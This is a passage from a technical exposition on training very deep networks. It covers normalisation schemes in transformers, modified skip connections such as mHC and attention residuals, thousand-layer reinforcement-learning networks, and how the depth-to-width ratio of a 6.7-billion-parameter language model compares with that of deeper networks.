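An extra block in a Pre-Norm transformer has no effect if its output weights are zero. So if a 512-block model ends training at a higher loss than a 256-block model, training has missed the lowest achievable loss, as it did in the plain image classifiers. The evidence that this happens with Pre-Norm is thin, because it comes from one 512-block run with an untuned step size. Srivastava and Kanan also tuned the step size for each method and depth. They report that Post-Norm, Peri-Norm and LayerNorm Scaling still broke down, but they do not list Pre-Norm among the failures. At its best step size for each depth, Post-Norm trained with up to 256 blocks and did much worse with 384. With 512 blocks, it diverged at every step size they tried.

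LayerRoPE replaces each normalisation layer's own gains with shared ones, which it scales and rotates by amounts that depend on the layer's position. It also applies gains to the outputs of the attention and feedforward parts. In trained models, these gains reduce each part's input from the residual stream and amplify the output it adds back. At 1.3 billion parameters, the stream's final variance was four times that of Pre-Norm, yet the loss was lower. This is evidence against Sun and colleagues' view that the stream's growth is itself the problem. The size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream may matter more.

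Srivastava and Kanan also trained models with 6.7 billion parameters on 11.7 billion tokens. The loss was 2.377 with LayerRoPE, 2.464 with LayerNorm Scaling, 2.545 with Pre-Norm and 7.172 with Post-Norm. Weight matrices can absorb LayerRoPE's gains too, so the Pre-Norm architecture can also achieve a loss of 2.377, and the trained Pre-Norm model ended at least 0.168 above its lowest achievable loss. All methods used the same untuned step size, so part of this gap may come from a step size that suits Pre-Norm poorly.

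### Models that alter the skip connections

Hyper-connections split the residual stream into several parallel streams, typically four, and mix them at each layer with a learned matrix. The skip path through many layers is then a product of matrices, which can explode or vanish like the products in plain networks. In a model with 27 billion parameters, *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that this product amplified signals by a factor of up to 3,000, and that the loss jumped at around step 12,000 as the gradients became unstable. Over 60 matrices, an average factor of 1.14 per matrix compounds to a gain of about 3,000.

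Their remedy restricts the mixing matrices to non-negative entries, with every row and column summing to 1. Such a matrix cannot lengthen a vector, and neither can a product of such matrices, so the skip path cannot explode. The average of the streams stays constant, but the differences between them can still vanish. If each of two streams keeps 0.9 of itself and takes 0.1 of the other, their difference is multiplied by 0.8 at every layer. The method adds 6.7 per cent to training time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, lists it among the model's main changes.

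Another design, attention residuals, replaces the running total with a weighted average of the earlier layers' outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) explains that each layer learns how much weight to give each earlier output, whereas an ordinary residual stream weights them all equally. The weights add up to 1, so the average is never longer than the longest output, and the layer's input does not have to grow with depth. The language model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a version that adds the outputs within each group of four transformer blocks and takes the weighted average of the group totals.

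### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, usually with networks of two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach given goals with networks of up to 1,024 layers. An actor network chooses the actions, and a critic made of two other networks estimates how likely each action is to lead to the goal.

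Each residual block has four dense layers, each followed by layer normalisation and the Swish activation, x/(1 + exp(−x)). This design avoids dead layers both because Swish has no flat part and because the normalisation before it keeps the inputs to a layer's activations from all being negative at the start of training.

Increasing depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied the time the robots spent near their goals by 2 to 5 in robotic-arm tasks, by more than 20 in long mazes and by more than 50 in humanoid tasks. Performance often jumped at a certain depth, such as 8 layers in one maze and 64 in another. In the hardest humanoid maze, it kept rising as depth increased to 256 and then 1,024 layers.

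Depth still caused problems in some settings. With 1,024 layers, the actor's loss exploded as soon as training started, so Wang and colleagues limited the actor to 512 layers and used 1,024 only in the critic. Extra depth did not help temporal-difference methods, which learn partly from their own predictions of future reward. It also helped little when the agent learned from a fixed dataset, where four-layer networks often did best.

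These scores measure success at a task, not how close the training loss came to its infimum. A poor score may also result from poor data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a deep and a shallow network on the same experience. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when a deep network had collected the experience, but both did badly when a shallow network had collected it.

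### The ratio of depth to width in a current language model

The 6.7-billion-parameter model that Srivastava and Kanan trained in 2026 has the same dimensions as the open-weight LLaMA-7B, with 32 blocks and a residual stream of width n = 4,096. The longest path through each block has four weight matrices, two in the attention part and two in the feedforward part. Adding the output layer gives a depth L of 129 weight matrices, so L/n is about 0.03.

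The next table compares this with the deepest networks above. The last column uses the earlier estimate, exp(−5L/(4n)), to give the typical size of the signal relative to its starting size in a plain, fully connected ReLU network with He initialisation and the same L and n. For the convolutional network, n is the number of channels. For the reinforcement learning critic, n is 256, the width in the experiments that compared depth with width.

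| Network | L | n | L/n | Signal in a plain ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7-billion-parameter language model | 129 | 4,096 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning critic | 1,024 | 256 | 4 | 0.007 |
| 512-block transformer | 2,049 | 128 | 16 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Plain convolutional network with orthogonal weights | 10,000 | 128 | 78 | 4 × 10⁻⁴³ |

The language model is so wide relative to its depth that even a plain ReLU network of the same dimensions would lose only about 4 per cent of its signal. The chance that such a network starts out dead is below 10⁻¹²³⁰, and it would need about 10¹²³³ layers for that chance to reach 50 per cent. The lower bound of Hu and colleagues for linear networks does not apply, because it requires the width to be smaller than the depth and this model is 32 times as wide as it is deep. The positive theorems do not cover the model either, because the widths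 they require for ReLU networks include a factor of L¹², which is about 2 × 10²⁵ here.

If the other three networks were plain ReLU networks with the same ratios, their signals would shrink substantially, and in the two deepest they would almost vanish. The convolutional network trained because it had orthogonal weights and tanh activations, and the other two trained because they had skip connections and normalisation.

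The language model also violates most premises of the theorems about dead layers. Its skip connections let signals bypass a dead layer. RMSNorm resets the size of the signal before each part of a block. The feedforward parts use SwiGLU, which multiplies a linear function of the input by a smooth gate and is not flat on any half-line. The attention parts are not the kind of fully connected layers the theorems cover, because their mixing weights depend on the input. But the weights start at random values, and the best prediction of the next token depends on the input, as the theorems require.

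*DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that departs further from those premises. Besides altering the skip connections, the model divides its feedforward layers into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. It uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time. An expert that the model never selects gets no gradient from the loss, much like a dead neuron, so part of such a network could stay untrained while the rest learns. To prevent this, DeepSeek-V4 adjusts during training how it assigns tokens, so that they are spread across the experts.
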